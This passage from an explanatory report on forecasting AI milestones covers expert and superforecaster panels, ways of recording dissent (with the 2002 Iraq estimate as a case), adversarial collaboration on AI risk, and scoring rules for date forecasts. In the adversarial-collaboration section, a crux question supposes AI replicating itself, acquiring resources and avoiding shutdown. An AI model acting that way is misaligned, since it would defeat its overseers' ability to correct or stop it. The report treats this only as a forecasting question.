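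A conditional median also gives every member's date equal weight, however unlikely that member thinks the event is. Someone who gives AGI a 5% chance this century may answer 2035 because they imagine it coming only through a surprise breakthrough in the next few years. A panel with more such sceptics would publish an earlier date. This probably doesn't explain why the superforecasters' date is earlier than the experts', since the median chance given to AGI was 80% in both groups.

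The 2100 limit also removes the latest dates, because an expert who expects AGI in 2150 counts towards the missing 20% along with those who expect it never. A condition of this kind is useful in practice because a forecast with any probability on "never" has no finite mean or variance to split.

Wave 8 also asked when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The nine-year gap between superforecasters and the public is the difference between their medians, and the institute's post gives no quartiles to show how uncertain respondents were. Superforecasters are usually more sceptical than experts, but here their median date was earlier.

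The question used a measure from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR fits a curve relating a model's chance of success to the time a human needs for the task. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 80%. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so eight hours is within the reliable range.

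The panel also forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Although the three medians were within half an hour of each other, one model had already passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left.

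Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated it most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. If Wave 8's panellists shared that bias, both ends of the pooled range would be too late.

### How a summary can lose the range

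In February 2026, the institute published LEAP's Wave 5, in which it asked when AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench. In its blog post, the institute reported medians of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public, and called superforecasters the "most bullish group".

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objected that the post had dropped the nuance of the full report. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes the report's summary, which explains why panellists disagreed about what the milestone would mean. Many thought AI does well on questions with plenty of data, such as weather and sport, and struggles with geopolitics. Others thought the benchmark favours AI because it compares many AI attempts with one fixed set of human forecasts from 2024.

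The quoted passages support the complaint only in part. The institute's post acknowledged that the significance of the achievement was debated, but it left out the reasons, which change how a reader should understand 2028. ForecastBench tests several AI systems every two weeks, and one respondent pointed out that, with enough attempts, one of them would eventually beat the score by chance. Someone who gives an early date for that reason isn't "bullish" about AI's judgement. Another superforecaster thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" for AI.

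Good Judgment did not complain about the missing years, but neither passage it quotes gives a range. A reader can't tell from them whether the middle 50% of the typical superforecaster's probability ran from 2027 to 2029 or from 2026 to 2040. The interval from the institute's trend line can't be used instead, because it ended in January 2028, two years before the median expert's date and five years before the public's.

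The dispute continued later in 2026, when the institute announced that several AI models were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* again objected to the comparison with forecasts from 2024. Two scores can be statistically indistinguishable because the forecasters are equally good or because the test is too noisy to tell them apart.

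## Recording dissenting views

Suppose ten forecasters each give a 10% chance that AI will cross a threshold before 2030. On a second panel of ten, one forecaster is certain that it will and the other nine are certain that it won't. Averaging the forecasts gives 10% for both panels, but only the second has a dissenter, because everyone on the first shares the same uncertainty about the date.

Suppose two panels of ten forecasters each give an average probability of 10% that AI will reach a dangerous capability threshold by a given date. On the first panel every member says 10%, while on the second one member says 100% and the other nine say 0%. A planner using the first panel's forecast can only prepare for a one-in-ten chance, but with the second, the planner can usefully ask the dissenter what she knows. She may have seen an unpublished test result that could persuade the other nine, or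 she may have misread the resolution criteria, in which case correcting her forecast would bring the average down to zero.

A dissent is a forecast or argument that differs materially from the consensus and appears beside it. The panel has to decide what "materially" means, preferably before it sees anyone's forecast. One workable rule is to count members as dissenting if their median date falls outside the middle half of the pooled forecast. For Ana, Ben and Chen, that half runs from mid-2028 to mid-2037, so Ana (2028) and Chen (2040) dissent and Ben (2031) doesn't. Ben also gives a 10% chance of a crossing before 2029.4, but that is ordinary uncertainty within his forecast rather than a dissent.

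Some researchers would go further and not merge such views at all. *Evaluating and selecting arguments in the context of higher order uncertainty* cites work arguing that simply pooling the beliefs of experts who disagree can overstate precision, and that a set of probabilities describes their position better. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates a related idea with a die. One side certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and at most 4/6. For a crossing before 2030, the panel's set of probabilities would be 0%, 25% and 100%. This set describes the disagreement accurately, but planners can't do much with a range that runs from impossible to certain, so it works better printed next to the pooled 42% than instead of it.

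### What each kind of record keeps

| Form of record | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Full spread of answers | How many people hold each view | Their reasons |
| Named individual forecasts | Who said what, so that readers can check track records | Some candour, if members fear for their reputation or job |
| Written rationales | Reasons in the members' own words | Readers' attention, since there may be thousands of pages |
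| Minority statement | The best case for one view, in a page or less | How many others partly agree |
| List of cruxes | What evidence would change people's minds | Disagreements that no single fact would settle |

LEAP publishes the spread of expert forecasts for many of its questions. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), the most optimistic quarter of its experts expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while the least optimistic quarter expected 10% or less. These figures show that the experts disagree a great deal, but readers would have to go to the rationales to find out why.

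Aliases are a useful compromise between names and anonymity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the data for a study of disagreement about AI risk, lists each participant's forecasts under an invented name and gives the participant's camp. Readers can check whether the answers "Gus" or "Stella" gave to different questions are consistent, without knowing who they are.

### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

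US intelligence agencies have long used minority statements. A National Intelligence Estimate gives their joint judgement on a question, and an agency that disagrees can add its own view. Tenet (2003), then director of central intelligence, defended the 2002 estimate on Iraq partly by arguing that the agencies encouraged and printed dissent.

According to *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), most agencies believed that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme. The estimate forecast that Iraq could make a weapon within several months to a year if it obtained fissile material from abroad, but probably not until 2007 to 2009 without it.

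The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. But it saw no compelling evidence of a comprehensive programme, so it declined to project a timeline for activities it did not see happening.

Much of the disagreement was about aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. All the agencies agreed that about 25,000 centrifuges made from tubes of that size could produce roughly two weapons' worth of highly enriched uranium a year. Most thought the tubes were for centrifuges. INR thought they were more likely for artillery rockets, given how many Iraq wanted, how it had tested them and how little it did to hide the purchases. Technical experts at the Department of Energy had also concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. The purpose of the tubes was a crux,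 a factual question whose answer would have brought the two sides closer.

A chart of the agencies' dates would have left most of this out. INR gave no date, and the Department of Energy agreed with INR about the tubes but still thought the programme had restarted, so it disputed a piece of evidence but not the conclusion. A panel on AI thresholds could easily have one member who thinks the question is too poorly defined to answer and another who accepts the consensus date but rejects the benchmark that everyone else relied on. Both should be able to record an objection without inventing a different date.

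Little of this dissent reached the public. The government released an unclassified version of the estimate the same month, and Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that it omitted the dissents by INR, the Department of Energy and the Air Force. The Air Force had objected to the claim that Iraq was developing drones mainly to deliver chemical and biological weapons. Where agencies disagreed, the public version used phrases like "most analysts believe", so readers could tell that somebody disagreed, but not who or why. *Primary Differences in the Key Judgments of the Classified National Intelligence Estimate* shows that the public version also dropped the words "We judge that" from the opening statement that "Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes.

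Readers may ignore a dissent even when it reaches them. Mother Jones describes an October 2002 summary written for President George W. Bush, which included the view of INR and the Energy Department's intelligence branch that the tubes were more likely for conventional weapons. Three months later, he said in the State of the Union address that Iraq was buying such tubes to build a nuclear weapon.

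In 2004, a US Senate committee reviewed the intelligence and sided with INR. *Nuclear Conclusions*, part of its report, found that the evidence did not support the judgement that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. This supports INR more strongly than a correct guess would, because the committee assessed what the agencies could have concluded at the time. But the case doesn't show that dissents are usually right, or that agencies always dissent when they should. The key judgements contain no dissent from the claim that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and investigators found no stockpiles of either after the invasion.

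### How the International AI Safety Report handles disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has contributors who disagree about AI at least as much as the agencies disagreed about Iraq. The same writing group included Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote an essay arguing that AI is a normal technology, and Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress suggests that it may take only a few years for AI to go from slightly speeding up research to being able to replace researchers.

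Bengio and colleagues write that AI progress through 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. They don't say in the summary how likely each of these is or which contributors expect it. The statement is compatible with almost anything that could happen by 2030, so almost anyone could sign it.

In describing its process, the report says that reviewers gave feedback, which the writers incorporated "where appropriate", but it mentions no procedure for recording dissent. A disclaimer states that the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of its chair, any individual contributor or the governments that supported it. This protects contributors from having the report's views attributed to them, but readers don't learn what the contributors think.

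This approach is reasonable because the report synthesises research and isn't a forecast. An advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries might also have found it hard to agree on a text to which each could add a minority statement. Still, a government that wanted to know how likely the third path is, and who expects it, would need other sources.

### An attempt to find out why people disagree

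In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study counted both human extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had earlier put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew AI well.

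The institute used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what would settle their dispute. Over eight weeks, the participants debated on an online forum and met members of the other camp in video calls, where they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The organisers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, then asked for in-depth forecasts on four. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely they would think a catastrophe was if that event happened.

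The two groups' views hardly changed. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some of this change had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited policymakers' and the public's stronger response to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

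One of the best cruxes was whether, before 2030, the evaluator METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

It may seem odd that such an important finding would settle so little. The arithmetic of cruxes helps to explain it. A forecaster's average over the possible answers has to equal her forecast today, or she should already have changed it. Suppose Ana and Chen are waiting for the result of a test, and each thinks it equally likely that the model will pass or fail. Suppose also that the result is as informative as their forecasts allow:

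- If the model passes, Ana's mean date moves from 2028 to 2027.5 and Chen's from 2040 to 2037.5. They are now 10 years apart.
- If it fails, Ana's moves to 2028.5 and Chen's to 2042.5. They are now 14 years apart.

The average gap is still 12 years. Now suppose Ana gives the model a 90% chance of passing and Chen gives it 10%. A pass would move their forecasts to 2027.9 and 2035.5, 7.6 years apart, and a fail would move them to 2028.9 and 2040.5, 11.6 years apart. The gap narrows either way, because one of them will be surprised.

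A panel seeking cruxes should look for questions on which its members expect different answers. These can be hard to find. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* says that if one question could greatly reduce a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

The camps also had mostly different cruxes. The concerned participants' best questions were about alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI capability, though often debated, didn't seem to be strong cruxes for either group.

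The study did locate the disagreement more precisely:

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force determining the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Severe harm from AI within the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

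If a panel had asked only the first question, it would have reported near-perfect agreement. The groups were 405 years apart on the second.

The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people can't disagree like this if they start from the same prior probabilities and each one's current probability is common knowledge. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that real people often don't meet these conditions, especially the one about shared priors. The two camps in the study did seem to have different priors. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

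Opponents who work together often change their minds slightly. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of the scholars surveyed described some change in their beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. New experimental results may shift views more than debate does. Parry and colleagues found that forecasts of biological risk converged into a noticeably narrower range after respondents saw the results of Active Site's laboratory trial and each other's forecasts.

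### The pilot on AI speeding up AI research

The 2025 pilot study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute covered a sharp speed-up in AI progress, which is closer to the kind of capability that developers set thresholds for. The 8 AI forecasting experts put the chance of a speed-up at 20%, and the 10 superforecasters put it at 8%. The researchers defined it as a tripling of the pace of progress for two years before 2029, measured by "effective compute", which combines larger computing budgets with better algorithms.

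When participants supposed that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, according to METR. Almost all of the change came from the superforecasters.

Other conditions had less effect. Participants would have learned little from AI beating humans on a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. The experts in the pilot thought a tripling would be more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

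The groups also disagreed about what a tripling would lead to. They forecast four extreme events, such as a doubling or halving of world energy use in one year or a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median probabilities were all below 0.5%, and the experts' were all above 18%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they supposed that progress had sped up threefold, or even tenfold, but a gap remained. Judging by their written reasons, the groups seem to have been partly imagining different things, since the experts generally took a tripling to imply AGI and the superforecasters were split.

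The 2023 study's 5% and METR's figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that month-long projects are a far better crux than anything in that study. The 5% is an average over both possible answers, whereas METR's figures apply only if AI succeeds at the projects. If it failed, the groups might stay as far apart as before. With 18 participants, a couple of unusual answers could also have moved the medians considerably.

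### Positions that a fair record has to include

Leaders of several AI companies expect human-level AI soon, and Wladawsky-Berger's summary puts their dates between 2026 and 2029. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* contrasts these leaders' warnings with its experts' forecasts. The leaders' main reason is a feedback loop in which AI that is good at coding and research helps build the next, better model. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years, according to Sarma and colleagues. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that he also expected AI to handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months.

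Demis Hassabis, speaking in India in February as head of Google DeepMind, was a little more cautious and said that AGI might arrive within five years (The Indian Express, *Artificial General Intelligence on the horizon within 5 years*, 2026).

Leaders of AI companies know about models that outsiders haven't seen, but they also raise money based on what they expect to build, and their dates are partly targets. A fair record of their forecasts should include all of this.

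LEAP's median expert expects AGI much later, in 2050 if it arrives this century. Some of the difference comes from definitions, because the Forecasting Research Institute set a demanding standard for AGI and asked when a majority of the panel would agree that it exists. Someone could consistently expect both Amodei's Nobel-level models in 2028 and LEAP's AGI in 2040.

A panel's median also combines forecasts made for many different reasons, so it doesn't represent a single school of thought. Sarma and colleagues describe one view that leads to dates like 2050, which is that present methods will run into limits and AGI will require new ones. Its proponents cite the finite supply of good training data, failures on unfamiliar tasks and weak causal reasoning. Sarma and colleagues think the first training runs costing $10 billion or more should provide evidence. The resulting models would strengthen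 the case for present methods if they handle truly new kinds of problem, and the case for new methods if they remain brittle despite the extra computing power.

The third position is that AI will transform the economy over decades, though it is often mistaken for a forecast that AI will stall. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity and the internet, transformative technologies that they still call normal. They expect the change to take decades because many bottlenecks lie between a capable model and a changed economy, as Narayanan explained in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*. Electricity, for example, did not bring productivity gains across US manufacturing until two to four decades after the first factories adopted it.

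Someone who sees AI as normal technology could accept 2028 as the date when a model first passes a test and still expect little economic change before 2045. Recording that person as a vote for "late" would be a mistake. Averaging wouldn't help much either. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains why it is hard to find a middle ground between that view and *AI 2027*.

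In a July talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) considered the framework correct unless some discontinuity occurs, for instance through AI improving itself. He takes that possibility seriously but doesn't think any milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. Both he and the company leaders therefore have reason to track the share of AI research that AI does, although they disagree about what a high share would lead to.

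### One date or several?

A legislature can write a single agreed date into a timetable, and a biosecurity agency can plan its budget around it. A single date also prevents cherry-picking. If a panel publishes forecasts of 2028, 2031 and 2040, a company that wants a subsidy can cite 2028 and a minister who wants to postpone a decision can cite 2040, both on the panel's authority.

But leaving out dissent doesn't prevent selective use, as the Iraq estimate shows. The public version contained hints of disagreement but not who dissented or why, and Bush presented only the majority's view of the tubes in his State of the Union address. Publishing the dissent at least lets other people notice what a speaker has left out.

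Recording dissent also helps planners see what to watch for, which they can't learn from a date like "2031" alone. For example, Ana thinks present methods are enough to reach the threshold, while Chen thinks it requires a new invention. Sarma and colleagues argue that structured disagreement matters more than consensus, because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ about facts, theories or values. More testing could settle a dispute about facts, but probably not one about how much risk is acceptable.

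The main worry about recording dissenting views is false balance. If 97 members of a panel say 2031 and three say 2060, giving each side a page makes the question look evenly divided. The panel can reduce this problem by stating how many members support each dissent and how much the dissent changes the result. For example, the linear pool for the three forecasters reaches 50% in 2031, but it would do so in 2029 without Chen and in 2033 without Ana.

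If Chen submits probabilities with her argument, the panel can also score her dissent by the same rule as the consensus, and readers can give her less attention if she keeps doing badly. Scoring also discourages people from dissenting just to protect themselves in case the majority is wrong. INR's refusal to name a date couldn't have been scored this way, but its claim about the tubes could have been checked.

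A panel can publish a consensus date and still record dissent. Ana, Ben and Chen could publish 2031 as their consensus date, with an 80% range from 2027.6 to 2042 and a 42% chance that AI crosses the threshold before 2030. Directly below, and in any summary, they could add two short dissents. Ana would write that she expects the crossing by 2029 because present methods are enough, and that she would move her date later if the next generation of models failed on unfamiliar problems. Chen would write that she expects it no earlier than 2035 because it requires an invention nobody has made, and that she would move her date earlier if those models succeeded.

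## Scoring a forecast of a date

Ana, Ben and Chen's panel has published a consensus date of 2031 and an 80% range from 2027.6 to 2042. If AI crosses the threshold in mid-2028, the consensus date will be two and a half years too late, but the range will include the actual date. To judge the forecast, readers need to know whether the panel's probabilities were reliable and whether its range was narrow enough to be useful.

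### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster who publishes date ranges is well calibrated if their 80% ranges contain the true date about 80% of the time. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) distinguishes calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated a forecast is. Anyone can measure sharpness on the day a forecast is published, but calibration also depends on what happens afterwards.

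A perfectly calibrated forecast can be useless. Imagine twenty capability thresholds, of which AI will cross ten before 2030. One forecaster gives every threshold a 50% chance. Another gives ten thresholds a 90% chance and the other ten a 10% chance, and AI crosses nine of the first group and one of the second. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but only the second has told a government which safeguards to build first.

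Standard checks can miss this difference. One common check is to record where in each forecast the outcome fell. If AI crosses the threshold in mid-2028, the outcome falls at the 75% point of Ana's curve. Over many forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's outcomes should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 rounds with four forecasters. An ideal one used all the available information, and a "climatological" one ignored current conditions and gave the same long-run distribution every time. The other two made biased forecasts whose errors cancelled out. All four passed the check, although the climatological forecaster's ranges were about 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's.

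Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated. Calibration comes first, because a narrow range that usually misses is worse than a wide one. Quantile averaging gave the panel an 80% range 4.3 years wide, compared with 14.4 years for the linear pool, but the narrower range is better only if ranges produced this way contain the true date about 80% of the time.

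### Four scoring rules

A scoring rule combines calibration and sharpness in a single number. In the rules below, the score is a penalty, so lower is better.

Some plausible scoring rules don't encourage honesty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened. For the question "Will this fair die land on six?", an honest forecaster says 17% and earns 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% earns 0.80.

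A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Let S(P, Q) be the penalty a forecaster expects for stating the distribution P while believing Q. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) defines a rule as proper if S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P, and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q.

The **Brier score** applies to yes-or-no questions. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

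(p − y)²

To see that honesty is best, let q be the forecaster's true belief. She expects a score of (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her answer doesn't affect q(1 − q). The other term, (p − q)², is zero if she states p = q and positive otherwise, so the Brier score is strictly proper. Ben, for example, believes there is a 25% chance of a crossing before 2030. His expected score is 0.1875 if he states 25%, and 0.25 if he states either 0% or 50%.

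The Brier score also rewards sharpness. Of the two calibrated forecasters of twenty thresholds, the one who always said 50% scores 0.25 and the other scores 0.09, which is better.

The **logarithmic score** is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For a date, p is the forecaster's probability density at the date the event occurred. The score heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out to be wrong. In Metaculus' example, moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the score by 0.009 if the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 if she is wrong. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that happens gets an infinite penalty. To avoid this, Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions and adds a small uniform density to every probability curve.

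The **continuous ranked probability score** (CRPS) applies to the whole curve F(t). For a threshold date T, it is

∫ (F(t) − 1{T ≤ t})² dt

where 1{T ≤ t} is 1 if AI has crossed the threshold by t and 0 if it hasn't. At each date, the squared term is the Brier score for "Will AI have crossed the threshold by now?" The CRPS adds these up over all dates, which gives an answer in years. For someone who is certain of one exact date, it is just the number of years by which that date is wrong.

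The **interval score** needs only a range. For an 80% range from L to U, it is the width, U − L, plus ten times the number of years by which the true date misses the range. The multiplier is 2/α, where α is the probability left outside the range, here 0.2. *When Stress Tests Miss the Risk* (2026) explains that the interval score reflects only two quantiles of a forecast, unlike the CRPS, which reflects all of them.

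### Scoring the panel's two forecasts

The linear pool gives a 42% chance that AI crosses the threshold before 2030, and quantile averaging gives 0%. If AI crosses it in mid-2028, the linear pool's Brier score for that question is (0.42 − 1)² = 0.34, and quantile averaging's is (0 − 1)² = 1.

The mid-2028 date is inside the linear pool's 80% range, so the pool's interval score is the range's width, 14.4. Quantile averaging's range is only 4.27 years wide, but it starts at 2030.87, which is 2.37 years after the date. The score adds ten times that gap to the width, giving 4.27 + 23.7 = 27.9.

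| Score (lower is better) | Linear pool, mid-2028 | Quantile averaging, mid-2028 | Linear pool, 2032 | Quantile averaging, 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, "before 2030" | 0.34 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Logarithmic | 1.79 | Infinite | 2.48 | 1.67 |
| CRPS (years) | 1.91 | 3.61 | 1.45 | 0.63 |
| Interval, 80% range | 14.4 | 27.9 | 14.4 | 4.3 |

The linear pool beats quantile averaging on every score if the crossing comes in mid-2028 and loses on every score if it comes in 2032, so one event can't show which method is better. Quantile averaging has the better interval score if the crossing comes between late 2029 and early 2036. But the linear pool gives that period a 30% chance, so losing once would hardly show that it was wrong.

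The scores can also conflict. If the crossing comes at the very start of 2030, quantile averaging has the better interval score, 12.9 against 14.4, but the linear pool has the better CRPS, 1.45 against 2.11. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even after infinitely many events. A panel should therefore choose its rule before the results come in, so that people can't pick the rule that favours their preferred forecaster.

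The CRPS is probably the best general choice for dates because it uses the whole curve and gives partial credit for being close. But it doesn't work if a forecaster thinks the event may never happen. If Chen gives "never" a 60% chance, her curve never rises above 40%. Once AI crosses the threshold, every later year adds at least 0.36 (0.6 squared) to her score, so the score grows without limit. The panel can solve this by scoring everyone only up to a fixed year, such as 2100.

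LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score and quantiles with a rule called the S-score, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Ben's 25% quantile is 2030. Under the S-score, his penalty is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 if the crossing comes two years earlier and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 if it comes two years later. The penalty per year is three times as high for a crossing before 2030 because he is supposed to consider that only a third as likely as a crossing after it.

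Prizes can undo the benefits of a proper scoring rule. The LEAP report acknowledges that large prizes for top performers may encourage people to give forecasts more extreme than their beliefs. If only the best of 300 forecasters wins, a cautious forecast will rarely come first, so someone who cares mainly about the prize may do better by gambling on an extreme one.

### Scoring before the event has happened

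A panel doesn't have to wait for the crossing to start scoring. It can treat each year as a separate yes-or-no question. If no AI system has crossed the threshold by the start of 2030, the Brier scores so far are:

| Has AI crossed the threshold by the start of | Ana | Ben | Chen | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028? | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 2029? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 2030? | 1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.17 |

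Each year without a crossing counts against Ana. Chen has a perfect record, but so does anyone who said 2060 or "never", because they all gave a crossing before 2030 no chance. Chen's forecast for 2035 to 2045 has not been tested yet.

The ranking can change overnight. If AI crosses the threshold on the first day of 2030, Ana's CRPS is 1.67 years, Ben's is 0.58 and Chen's is 8.33. Chen, who had the best record of the three the day before, now has by far the worst. A planner who had started to ignore Ana in 2029 because of her scores, and relied on Chen instead, would have chosen the worse forecast.

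The opposite bias appears if a panel scores only the thresholds AI has crossed. Suppose it has forecast dates for twenty thresholds and AI crosses six of them by 2030. Those six are the early ones, so anyone who gave early dates for everything will look good. The panel can avoid this by asking about all twenty thresholds at fixed dates and scoring the ones AI hasn't crossed too.

On Metaculus, a question such as "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?" can resolve "yes" at any time, but "no" only in 2030. Metaculus averages each person's score over the life of a question. If the average covered only the days before the event, forecasters could game the rule by saying nearly 100% at the beginning, when only a "yes" could end the question, and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus therefore includes the days between an early "yes" and the planned closing date in the average, with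 a score of zero. Zero is neutral on its scale and higher is better, so people who correctly predict an early event can be disappointed by how little they gain.

### Too few events, with a common cause

Panels on dangerous AI capabilities have only a handful of thresholds against which to check their calibration, while weather forecasters have thousands of days. Even if the events were unrelated, it would take about thirty of them to have a good chance of telling a forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the truth 80% of the time from one whose ranges contain it only 60% of the time.

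AI thresholds are closely related. If AI progresses faster than a panel expected, it will probably cross most of them early. Suppose the panel gives each of twenty thresholds a 50% chance of being crossed by 2030. If the crossings were independent and the panel well calibrated, the number crossed would almost always be between 6 and 14, so under independence a result of 18 would be strong evidence against the panel.

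But if each pair of events has a correlation of 0.5, the twenty questions contain about as much information as two independent ones: 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5) = 1.9. AI could then cross 18 of the thresholds even though 50% was a reasonable probability for each. The panel may have been badly calibrated, or progress may have been at the fast end of what the panel thought possible, and the results alone can't show which. Metaculus reduces the weight of highly correlated questions in its tournaments, which keeps one surprise from determining who wins but adds no independent evidence.

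The same problem affects comparisons between people. If AI crosses all twenty thresholds early, Ana will beat Chen twenty times, but those wins may mostly reflect one correct judgment about the pace of AI rather than twenty separate demonstrations of skill.

### Short-range questions

A panel can't wait decades for feedback, but it can ask questions that resolve soon. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts in Wave 8 for METR's time horizon at the end of 2026, and these will be ready to score in January 2027.

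The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Introducing Rolling Question Formats* describes a way to get many such questions from one. Forecasters estimate the chance of an event in the next six months, for example that Chinese forces will fire on another country's vessel in the South China Sea. Each month, the six-month period moves forward by a month, creating a new question. A panel could forecast in the same way whether a developer will declare a biological threshold crossed. Over three years it would have 36 questions, but each period shares five months with the next, so only six cover entirely separate periods.

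Short-range questions test some beliefs better than others. If Ana bases her date on a steady trend in test scores, next year's scores are a fair test of her reasoning. Chen thinks AI needs an invention nobody has made, but she could also expect scores to keep rising until someone makes it. She might do well on every short-range question and still be wrong about the invention. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe good short-range proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive" and propose also scoring people on how well they predict each other's judgements.

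### Predicting another group's forecast

One such method is reciprocal scoring. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that don't communicate, and ask each person to predict the median forecast of the other group. They can then score everyone immediately, even on a question about 2100.

The case for this method, despite the concern that it rewards conformity, is that people who expect the other group to work hard and reason well can best predict its answer by looking for the truth themselves. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which three people estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize if they all agree. They could win by all saying zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. But if everyone knows that one of them always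 does the serious modelling, the others can match her only by doing it too.

To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The Brier group competed for prizes based on accuracy, the reciprocal group competed to match a panel of superforecasters, and the control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter. The median errors, on a standardised scale where lower is better, were −0.53 for the Brier group, −0.52 for the reciprocal group and −0.34 for the control group. The superforecasters scored −0.87.

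These figures compare only people's median forecasts. When Karger and colleagues also included the 5%, 25%, 75% and 95% quantiles, the Brier group did somewhat better than the reciprocal group, at −0.61 against −0.51. This could be a warning for panels that publish ranges, but the measure adds up the squared distance of every quantile from the outcome, so it penalises wide ranges even when they reflect the forecaster's real uncertainty. The Brier group may have scored better only because it gave narrower ranges.

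The experiment shows that predicting other people's forecasts can motivate people about as well as predicting the truth, at least on questions that resolve within a month. Long-range questions about AI are harder. Karger and colleagues discuss four ways in which the method can fail:

- **Expected bias.** A forecaster who thinks the other group is too optimistic does better by copying its optimism. Karger and colleagues' answer is to recruit people with strong records, but nobody has a long record on AI thresholds.
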